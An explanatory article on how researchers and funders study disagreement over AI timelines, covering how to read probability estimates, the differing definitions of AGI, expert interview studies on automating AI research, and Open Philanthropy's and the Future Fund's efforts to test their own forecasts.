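# How expert interviews and forecasting platforms are used to study disagreement over AI timelines

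## What a timeline estimate is and why people collect them

An AI timeline estimate is a person's set of probabilities for when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Professionals who study AI give very different estimates. Some put most of the probability within the next few years (short timelines), and others put most of it decades away (long timelines). Funders and governments have to plan around these dates, so some researchers now try to find out why informed people disagree so widely. They interview and survey experts, offer prizes for good arguments, and record debates between people on opposite sides. They also study forecasting platforms, websites such as Metaculus that collect many people's probabilities for the same question and publish a combined forecast.

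### How to read an estimate

People tend to quote a timeline as a single year, but a full estimate is a rising curve. For every date, it gives the person's probability that the event will have happened by then. The median date is the year when the curve crosses 50%, meaning the person thinks the event is as likely to come before it as after. The gap between the dates when the curve reaches 25% and 75% is a useful measure of spread, or how unsure the person is.

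Suppose that Ana and Ben both give 2035 as their median for the same event. Ana's 25% and 75% dates are 2033 and 2037. Ben's are 2030 and 2050. With a bell curve for Ana, and for Ben a curve with a long tail towards later years, their probabilities come out roughly like this:

| Event has happened by | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5% | 25% |
| 2033 | 25% | 40% |
| 2035 | 50% | 50% |
| 2037 | 75% | 55% |
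| 2050 | over 99% | 75% |

Ana and Ben have similar medians, but the probabilities they give for arrival by 2030 differ by a factor of five, which matters to someone deciding whether to be ready by then.

Real estimates tend to look more like Ben's. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord works through a probability curve published by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among people with short timelines. The curve shows when Kokotajlo expected AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single likeliest year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and his middle 80% ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. By US presidential term, the probabilities were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later.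 A minister who heard "four years" would probably take it to mean three to five, a much narrower range than Kokotajlo's.

Ord suspects that much of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. One side says AI could transform the world within a few years, and the other says ten or twenty years is more likely. Both statements can be true of one person's estimate, as they are of Ord's, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Ord also argues that everyone should have a broad distribution, because equally well-informed people disagree and nobody can assume that the others are the ones who are mistaken. This is a good argument against committing to one side's date. It is weaker against a forecaster who has evidence the others haven't yet taken in, which happens fairly often in a field that changes month by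 month.

Some published dates also carry a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the spring 2026 answers of experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey. They gave 2039, 2050 and 2065 as their 25%, 50% and 75% dates for artificial general intelligence. Those dates assume that it arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. A person who held these numbers would put the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would not reach an even chance until the late 2050s.

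### The event, the date and the effects

These questions most often ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work, though each source defines it differently. A second target, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), comes from the surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace and others run at the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports one of these surveys, defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to leave out tasks that inherently require a human, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone adopted them. HLMI is the stricter target because "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery, while most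 definitions of AGI cover only cognitive work.

Two people who quote different years may therefore be talking about different events. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, separates "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including devising new scientific theories and composing symphonies. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so two people with the same view of the future could quote 2028 and 2033. The LEAP definition is much stricter than Legg's minimal one. It requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical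 tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Other definitions are looser, and Ord mentions an article in *Nature* which argued that the AI of early 2026 already counted as AGI.

People can also agree on the event but disagree about the date. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each drew a curve for the year when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Forethought reproduces the three curves together. They had the same general shape and overlapped a good deal, but their medians were far apart even though the forecasters shared a definition of the event.

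Disagreements about AI's effects are easier to miss. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains two scenarios with the same level of technology, in which AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In one, labour markets adapt, people find many new kinds of work and the economy booms. In the other, firms push humans out of most tasks and the profits largely go abroad. The office's 2023 scenarios treated AI use and job losses as one uncertainty, but the 2026 edition separates them to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. Individual forecasters also make this kind of distinction. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because he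 thinks such models lack basic abilities to learn. Someone who looked only at how little office employment had changed might guess that Patel's timeline was long.

### Who gives the estimates

Staff at the AI companies see the next generation of systems before anyone else does. They are also people who chose to work on AI, often because they expected a great deal of it, and their leaders have money to raise. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*

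A review of expert forecasts by an organisation that gives career advice notes problems with the forecasts of AI company leaders but still gives them some weight, because the leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Academic AI researchers are a broader group, and the hope of raising capital influences them less. But Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape progress. The essayist Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that many of these people built a vision program or taught a robot arm to assemble cars, and may never have thought about AI timelines before they were surveyed.

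Economists know how long earlier technologies took to spread through firms, and how one slow step in production can hold back gains everywhere else, but few have seen an unreleased model. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) therefore compared academic economists with AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

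Superforecasters are people with top accuracy records on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments. They need not know much about AI, but they have practice at turning scattered evidence into a probability and learning from their scores. Users of forecasting platforms get similar practice, and Metaculus gives more weight to those who have been right before. 80,000 Hours cautions that skill at near-term political questions may not carry over to something without precedent, and that the people who choose to forecast AI on Metaculus seem unusually interested in it. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives some support to the first concern, finding that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did over the 18 months to October 2026, while company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly.

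The groups also overlap. Eli Lifland helps lead Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters, and writes some of the best-known short-timeline forecasts. Erdil co-founded the research group Epoch AI and now works at Google DeepMind.

### Why funders and governments want them

Timeline estimates affect which projects are worth starting. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact, and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. On those numbers the book is still worth writing, though the case is weaker on Kokotajlo's curve. A funder choosing between a quick policy project and a new research field faces the same calculation on a larger scale. Governments have a similar interest in timelines but often decline to assign probabilities. For the OECD report *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026)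 interviewed nine technical experts and asked them, among other things, when, if ever, AI would exceed human performance on most relevant capabilities. The answers varied widely and the experts had little confidence in them. The report presents four scenarios, from a stall to an acceleration, without assigning probabilities. The Government Office for Science likewise offers its scenarios for testing policies and planning for contingencies, without addressing how likely each scenario is.

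The reasons behind an estimate can be more useful to a planner than the date itself, because they show which developments to watch for. If one person says 2035 because electricity and chips will run short, and another says 2035 because the field still lacks some key idea, a glut of cheap power should change the first person's estimate but not the second's. Reasons also show where research funding could narrow a dispute. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe one such case from their attempts to date an "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading company would keep even if that meant firing its human software engineers. They had been extrapolating the time horizon, a measure by the evaluator METR of the longest tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, with length defined by how long the tasks take skilled humans. Forecasters disagree strongly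 about whether that trend will steepen as AI improves, and this one assumption can lead to vastly different dates.

### The spread in late 2026

Researchers have polled AI experts about timelines since at least 2009, and for a long time the answers hardly changed. An old joke, known as Platt's Law, is that transformative AI is always about thirty years away. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, then dropped to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Over roughly the same period, the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus shrank from about 50 years to about five. "Short timelines" once meant ten to twenty years, which is now what many people with long timelines expect.

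The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, has one of the shortest current forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group gives a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the automated researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The largest single cause of the change was a METR report on Anthropic, from which the group calculated that AI was already speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Even their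 most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A surprise of that size is evidence both of faster progress and of an error somewhere in the model, which the group has not yet pinpointed.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo published on 27 November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but that year alone doesn't show the 20% chance he gives to drastic change before 2029. He attributed most of the gap between their forecasts to disagreement over whether AI systems with a fixed stock of computing power and data could keep improving AI research long enough to fit about ten years of progress into six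 months. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not, while Erdil thinks the evidence so far is too thin to give it high odds.

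## How researchers interview AI experts and what they learn

Few experts publish the full reasoning behind their timelines, so researchers have to ask them for it. They mostly use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a fixed list of questions but follows up on whatever the expert brings up. A survey can reach thousands of people but records little about why they answered as they did. Interviewers can ask for those reasons and check what someone means by a word like "automation", though they talk to far fewer people.

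Vael Gates carried out an early and unusually large set of interviews with 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. Gates picked nearly all of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. The interviewees answered cold emails, received payment and talked for 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom, according to Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which released 11 of the conversations. Gates asked whether AI would ever have the cognitive abilities to do all current human jobs, and if so when. Of the 97, 73 said at some point in the conversation that it would. About a third of those 73 gave a date within 50 years, and 40% thought it would take between 50 and 200 years.

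Later interviewers have asked more narrowly about the automation of AI research, because much of the gap between short and long timelines depends on it. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about it in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The paper describes their method in enough detail to follow it step by step.

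### Choosing people and asking questions

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found seven by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and contacting people who had written relevant papers. Another eight came from conference workshops on related subjects, and the other ten through professional contacts and referrals. The team asked early interviewees to suggest others who had thought hard about the subject or who might disagree with them. Referrals tend to keep a study inside one social circle. Asking for dissenters is an easy way to counter this, though it only reaches dissenters whom the first interviewees know.

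The final group had seven current employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) and four former ones. Nine were academics, five of them PhD students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

The interviewer defined each key term when it first came up. An intelligence explosion meant AI building better AI, which in turn builds better AI, faster each time, until people are no longer needed. The team loosely defined systems that automate AI research as those "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They chose this over a stricter definition, which required AI to be able to replace any remote research worker at a leading company, because they wanted people to describe the future they had in mind without being led. The disadvantage is that two people can agree that such systems are coming soon while one pictures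 a good coding assistant and the other an autonomous scientist.

The interviews had 14 core questions. The early ones asked how the person expected AI to speed up AI research in the coming years, what that would look like, and whether they expected an intelligence explosion or doubted parts of the idea. Later questions covered what companies would do with such systems, and then risks and regulation. The interviewer probed how confident people were and often asked what evidence would change their minds.

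The interviewer didn't ask for a date or a probability in any of the core questions, so the study is about the reasoning behind timelines, and its results can't be compared with a survey median. The interviewer also asked people to compare their expectations with *AI 2027*, summarising the scenario for anyone who hadn't read it, and soon afterwards asked directly about an intelligence explosion. By then, everyone had the same dramatic example in mind. The answers to the open questions at the start are less likely to have been influenced by it.

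### Turning conversations into counts

After transcribing the recordings and removing names, the lead author read the transcripts and attached short labels, or codes, to passages. For example, passages saying that a chip shortage would slow progress all got the same code. Researchers call this inductive coding because the codes come from the transcripts rather than a list made beforehand. The lead author then grouped related codes into themes and counted how many transcripts contained each theme.

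The team used Anthropic's model Claude for the charts that sort people into camps. Claude processed each anonymised transcript in a separate session, using a structured prompt. In the example they published, the prompt told Claude to extract quotations about whether companies would release AI systems capable of AI research or keep them for internal use, and then assign a number: 1 for internal use, 2 for uncertain or conditional, 3 for public release and 0 for no clear position. Claude also had to record whether the person had stated the view outright or only implied it.

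### From coding help to autonomous research

Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described roughly the same path. AI tools first make programmers faster, with people checking the work. Then AI takes over parts of a research project while people set the direction, and eventually it runs whole cycles of research alone. The interviewees disagreed about whether today's methods would lead to that last stage. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a follow-up essay, reports that 12 of the 21 people who gave a clear answer expected current scaling trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human researchers. The most common reason for doubting that this would happen soon was the belief that it first requires a breakthrough, perhaps in memory, creativity or the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

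One professor in the study by Field and colleagues saw no obstacle even to automating the work of a PhD student. In the professor's view, much of that work is a huge search through the choices involved in building and training a model, which AI can do given enough computing power. A PhD student disagreed, arguing that the most important ideas are those that change a field's direction, and that often nobody can recognise them in advance. If experts can't tell which ideas are good, it is hard to see what data or feedback would teach a model to do so.

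These two people were talking about different parts of the job, having research ideas and carrying them out. Of the 25 interviewees, 15 drew some version of this distinction, including both optimists and sceptics, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two interviewees thought the hard part was choosing between ideas, since a model can already generate plenty of them.

A year earlier, Owen (2024) had found the same distinction in interviews with eight other researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*. In the first half of each hour-long interview, the researchers described their working day and said which of their tasks AI might automate within five years. In the second half, Owen showed them two test tasks for AI agents and asked how much time they would save if AI could do work like that. One task was to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient variant,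 retrain the model and report how well it worked. The other was to find a bug in code that runs on graphics chips.

All eight researchers expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two expected only modest help, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected agents that could carry out experiments from plain-language instructions. Owen concluded that researchers mostly agreed on what the hard problems were but had very different intuitions about when they would be solved.

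In the second half of the interview, the two pessimists also doubted that an AI able to do both test tasks would speed up research very much, which a question about dates would not have revealed. They may have expected AI to have about the same abilities as their colleagues did, but disagreed about how useful those abilities would be. One interviewee argued that when a project is truly new, writing the code yourself is part of how you understand it. Better coding models alone wouldn't necessarily change the mind of someone who thinks this.

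### Computing power as the limit

Field and colleagues' interviewees named computing power more often than any other constraint. It came up in 11 interviews, compared with five for data. Some of the 11 saw a shortage of computing power as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others saw it as a physical limit that could rule out explosive growth.

In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about how limited computing power for experiments might constrain AI progress. They asked the interviewees to suppose that AI had already automated AI research, rather than to predict when it would. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) includes the full script. In the scenario, 30 digital copies replace each employee of an AI company. Each copy has the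 same skills as the employee but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company can put 900 times as much thinking into research. The computing power available for experiments keeps growing only at its usual rate.

Each interviewee picked a project that had taken them at least a month, estimated how long it would take under these conditions, and named the bottlenecks that would stop it from going even faster. For each bottleneck, the interviewer asked whether the extra labour could be used to get around it. The interviewees then estimated the pace of the whole field. The table gives one estimate from each person and the speed-up it implies.

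| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Would take | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

None of the researchers interviewed thought that 900 times as much thinking would produce close to 900 times the progress, and most said this was because experiments take time to run on a limited number of chips. They disagreed about how much more a company could learn from the same chips by thinking harder about what to run. One researcher estimated that allocating staff and computers better would bring a 5% gain, while another estimated a gain of 10 to 100 times, with very wide uncertainty. The estimates also depended on the period considered. Researcher 4 thought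 the first three years' worth of progress would come ten times faster, but ten years' worth only about three times faster.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about nearly the same point. Fitting ten years of progress into six months means a 20-fold speed-up, and only one of these five people gave a figure that high. That slightly favours Erdil, but the scenario assumed the copies stayed at human ability, while Kokotajlo expects AI researchers to keep getting better. All five people came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought describes them as most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

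### What would change their minds

Milestones come up in 22 of the 25 transcripts collected by Field and colleagues. Coding ability was the most common, appearing in eight. One professor wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code with no mistakes, enough to rebuild most of a standard machine learning library. Several people pointed to METR's time horizon, and one laboratory researcher used it to estimate a date. If the horizon doubles every four months and 40-hour tasks are about five doublings away, models will reach them about 20 months after the interviews, in spring 2027. That date depends on the assumed doubling rate, which other experts can dispute directly.

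Five people wanted to see a demonstration, such as an AI training a small model almost entirely by itself, even if unreliably. Three wanted a measured gain in researchers' productivity, and one of them specified a tenfold gain. People who thought ideas were the obstacle set different tests. A researcher at a large technology company would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models got better at judging research ideas in areas they hadn't trained on. The PhD student who doubted that language models could have field-changing ideas wanted to see an AI propose a new way of training models and show that it worked at large scale. Despite these doubts, the student expected AI to find much more efficient training methods within a year or two.

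By August 2026, AI had reached some of the milestones. Field mentions a system from the company Sakana that has produced peer-reviewed workshop papers, and a setup by the researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent edits code, trains a model, keeps or discards the change and starts again. Field also lists top scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad as coming after the interviews, but one interviewee cited those results while being interviewed. An obvious next step is to ask the people who named these milestones whether they have changed their minds. Until someone does, nobody knows whether the milestones were real tests of their views or just reasonable replies to an interviewer's question.

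### Laboratories and universities

Field and colleagues found the clearest split between frontier companies and universities. Most current company employees thought the path to automated AI research was clear. Academics' views varied, and several saw major obstacles that would require new concepts to overcome. Every company employee said that colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself and that their leaders encouraged these discussions. Academics had often given the idea little thought, and some saw a professional risk in bringing it up. One PhD student said that talking about an intelligence explosion at a university could get someone dismissed as a crackpot.

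People on the laboratory side mostly attributed the split to first-hand experience. They had watched models improve for years while confident arguments about what AI could never do turned out to be wrong. Academics talked more about professional culture, citing their field's long history of broken promises and a peer review system that rewards finding fault. One professor said that academics who don't criticise appear not to know enough. Interviewees also mentioned self-selection, since people who believe strongly in AI tend to leave universities for the companies building it. The more sceptical ones pointed to money, saying that laboratories answer to investors and gain from exaggeration.

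If laboratory staff have seen evidence that others haven't, their shorter timelines deserve extra weight, but if the companies simply hire people who already expected short timelines, the agreement among staff adds little. The four former employees are a useful check because they have seen the inside and no longer work there, and their views were mixed. This suggests that inside experience alone doesn't lead people to agree, although four people can't show much, and some may have left because they had doubts.

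First-hand experience can also mislead. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that the company's survey of how its staff used AI models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the framing was a problem, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The staff may still have been right that things were speeding up, as the AI Futures Project's calculation from another METR report suggests.

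The explanation based on commercial incentives is harder to judge. The interviews were anonymous, so nobody could have raised money by exaggerating in them. Laboratory staff have since said similar things in public. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. According to Field, the signatories warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research. Asking for ways to slow development is an unusual way to promote a product, but warning that your technology is almost too powerful is also good advertising, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

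The experts who stand apart on AI timelines seem to be those at a handful of frontier companies and those who work on AI safety, rather than people in business generally. Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, defining AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93 and AI safety researchers 1.86. On whether existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, industry was slightly more doubtful than academia, at 2.29 against 2.40, while safety researchers averaged 3.57. The groups were small, with 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, most of whom came from one fellowship, but the result fits the later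 interviews, where participants from big technology firms and start-ups also mostly saw major obstacles.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, write that people with similar training who work in the same place and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Many interviewees, however, thought their own colleagues mostly shared their views. These impressions are weaker evidence than asking the colleagues directly, and people who disagree with the prevailing view in their office may keep quiet about it.

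### How much weight the counts can bear

About 14% of the people Field and colleagues invited agreed to be interviewed. Those who gave up an hour to talk about AI improving itself probably find the idea more interesting, and perhaps more plausible, than the 157 who didn't take part. The team also sought out people who had written about it or attended workshops on it. Of the 25 interviewed, 20 ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but this is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, and the team does not claim to have found a consensus. Comparisons between groups rest on even fewer people. The sample included seven laboratory employees and nine academics, so one person changing their mind would move a group's share by 11 to 14 percentage points.

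Theme counts record only what people mentioned, so they may understate how many hold a view. Eleven people brought up computing power as a limit, but the other 14 did not deny that it was one. Some may have run out of time or thought it too obvious to mention. The counts also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Leibowich and the other interviewers asked all five of their interviewees directly what would hold a project back, and most named computing power.

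Interviewees also change their answers as they talk. Of the 30 researchers who told Gates at some point that human-level AI would never arrive, nine also gave a date for it in the same conversation. When Gates contacted interviewees again five or six months later, about half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. An interviewer who presents arguments and asks for a response partly changes the opinions the study is meant to measure.

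The coding also adds some uncertainty. One person, who had also conducted interviews, did all the inductive coding for Field and colleagues. They did not calculate inter-rater reliability, the rate at which two coders working separately give a passage the same label. Using Claude for the charts reduces the risk that a coder's expectations affect the results, but a model can also misread a hedged answer, and its errors may all be biased in the same direction. If a second person had coded even five transcripts, readers would have some idea of the error rate.

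Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Field and colleagues write in their summary that 17 of 25 people expected companies to keep advanced research systems increasingly to themselves. In the detailed results, 20 people gave a clear answer, and ten of them expected this. Adding the six with mixed views brings the total to only 16. The number who rejected the possibility of AI improving itself is also given as one in one passage and two in another. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but differences of two or three people are too small to rely on.

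Findings deserve the most confidence when different teams reached them with different people. Owen's eight interviewees distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying out experiments, and so did most of the 25 people Field's team interviewed a year later. Computing power came up as a limit in both studies and in the one by Leibowich and colleagues.

Outsiders need the transcripts to check the coding. Gates published a large set, and Field later ran 42 of them through Claude to find the most common objections to worrying about AI. Field then turned the top nine into the statements for the 2025 survey. For the interviews that summer, the team promised participants it would delete even the anonymised transcripts once the research was complete. Laboratory employees might not have talked so freely without that promise, but it means anyone who doubts the counts will have to do new interviews.

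## How funders seek out views that differ from their own

A funder has to act on some view of when powerful AI will arrive, whereas researchers who interview experts can publish a disagreement and leave it unresolved. At Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, a working timeline helps set priorities among causes that include risks from AI, as Tom Davidson explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. The organisation has published a good deal about its attempts to find out whether its timelines are wrong.

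A funder tends to get advice from people who already agree with it, because they are the ones who apply for its grants, take its jobs and go to its meetings. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to do so. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead the organization, wrote that he had changed his mind dramatically about the importance of AI risk. Over the same few years, he had also changed his mind about the people and ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. Both changes may have been right, but an outsider can't tell how much he was persuaded by the arguments and how much he was influenced by the people around him.

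### Asking advisers

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a major priority. He defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and thought there was at least a 10% chance of it being developed within 20 years. Without that belief, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of the organisation's causes, but a lower priority.

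Karnofsky gave surveys little weight because he thought most respondents answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three other early-career researchers, they listed the core problems that AI had not yet solved. Karnofsky wanted to know whether a few broad breakthroughs might solve most of them, or whether each would need its own. None of the problems clearly required decades of trial and error, and the group's estimates together pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

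He acknowledged that the advisers were close friends of his, fairly junior, and not a representative sample of researchers. He also acknowledged that much of the other evidence came from undocumented conversations, so readers couldn't check it. He would have liked a long discussion among leading researchers from many fields, but thought it might take years to arrange, if it was possible at all. He also wrote down what could have brought his estimate below 10%, such as a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems or lower odds from the advisers. Few funders publish anything like this, though both of those conditions depended on the same small group of advisers.

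Ten years later, most forecasters would consider Karnofsky's 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 reasonable or low, so his friends didn't mislead him much. But friends who shared a mistaken assumption would have seemed just as convincing to him at the time.

### Reports and outside reviewers

Five years later, Karnofsky described another problem with conversations. Before acting on its view of AI, Open Philanthropy had asked AI researchers and economists to find flaws in it, but the staff couldn't state the argument precisely enough for anyone to criticize. So they wrote long technical reports and asked outside specialists to review them.

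The reports took very different approaches. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model as big as a human brain, and when someone could afford it. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, asked what probability of AGI a person should assign if they knew only how long people had tried to build it, how much labour and computing power they had used, and that they hadn't yet succeeded. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, compared the results with a survey of AI researchers and gave his own conclusion.

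| Basis of the estimate | By 2036 | By mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |
| Cost of training a brain-sized model | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Past effort alone | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's conclusion | over 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about two-thirds |

Machine learning researchers reviewed Cotra's report, economists reviewed Davidson's work on growth, and academics who study probability reviewed his estimate from past effort. Some reviewers were positive, including the economist Benjamin Jones, who found the growth report balanced and thought-provoking. Hájek and Strasser, who reviewed the estimate from past effort, were more critical. They thought a final figure of 7.3% was far too precise for such vague inputs, and that a wider range would be better. Karnofsky acknowledged significant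 disagreements in the reviews but said that none showed a report contradicting a clear expert consensus. That standard was easy to meet, since he also argued that no field of experts on the question existed.

Outside reviewers can criticise a report, but they don't choose which reports get written. Six of the nine pieces in Karnofsky's summary table were Open Philanthropy's own, according to *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*. Some criticism also stays private. According to Joe Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, an academic economist reviewed his report on the risk of AI seeking power but declined to make the review public in the same format as the others. Karnofsky agreed that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. He thought waiting for a mature field to form would be a mistake, and that publishing the argument widely was the best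 way to attract people who could refute it.

### The Future Fund's prize

A prize lets critics put themselves forward. On 23 September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed its mind about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) listed the fund's probabilities at the time and the changes to them that would earn money. It defined AGI roughly as AI able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or anything that would transform the world as much.

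| Claim | Current estimate | Change that would win $500,000 | Change that would win $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | to 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | to 30% | none offered |
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI comes by 2070 | 15% | to 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

The estimates were Nick Beckstead's. He ran the fund, and he did not claim that his colleagues shared his views. He also drew heavily on Open Philanthropy's reports, including Davidson's estimate of 8% by 2036, so the two funders' views were far from independent.

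The thresholds made it somewhat easier to win by arguing for later dates. Beckstead's starting estimate of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. To bring him down to 10%, or 1 to 9, an entrant needed evidence 2.25 times as likely in a world without AGI by 2043 as in a world with it. Raising him to 45% took evidence about 3.3 times as likely in the world with AGI. For the $1.5 million prize, the factors were about 8 for lowering his estimate and 12 for raising it.

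Entrants could reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake. The fund therefore planned a second panel of superforecasters, chosen by Good Judgment Inc. This panel could direct at least $200,000 to an entrant whom the fund had wrongly refused a large prize, but it would see only some of the entries that readers had nominated or voted up. The fund also expected that a large prize would probably go to work that got a lot of positive attention or that people it trusted had recommended. A good argument that was unpopular with readers and the people the fund trusted could have been passed over before either panel read it.

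The prize was never properly tested. On 10 November 2022, as FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned and wrote that they would probably be unable to honour many of the grants they had promised, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid and suggesting that entrants save their work for a contest at Open Philanthropy.

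### The AI Worldviews Contest

*Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) appeared on 21 November, eleven days after the resignations. The contest opened in March 2023 and closed on 31 May, and offered six prizes totalling $225,000, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Entrants had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if AGI arrived by 2070. The first question set a high standard for AGI: AI that people could quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less.

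The judges were Open Philanthropy employees whose estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, according to Open Philanthropy (2023). Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and the other third on whether it clarified the concepts involved. Entrants didn't have to move a judge's estimate past a threshold. The organisation kept the judges' names secret so that entrants wouldn't write for one person's opinions, but it also told them that its published work on AI broadly represented the panel's views.

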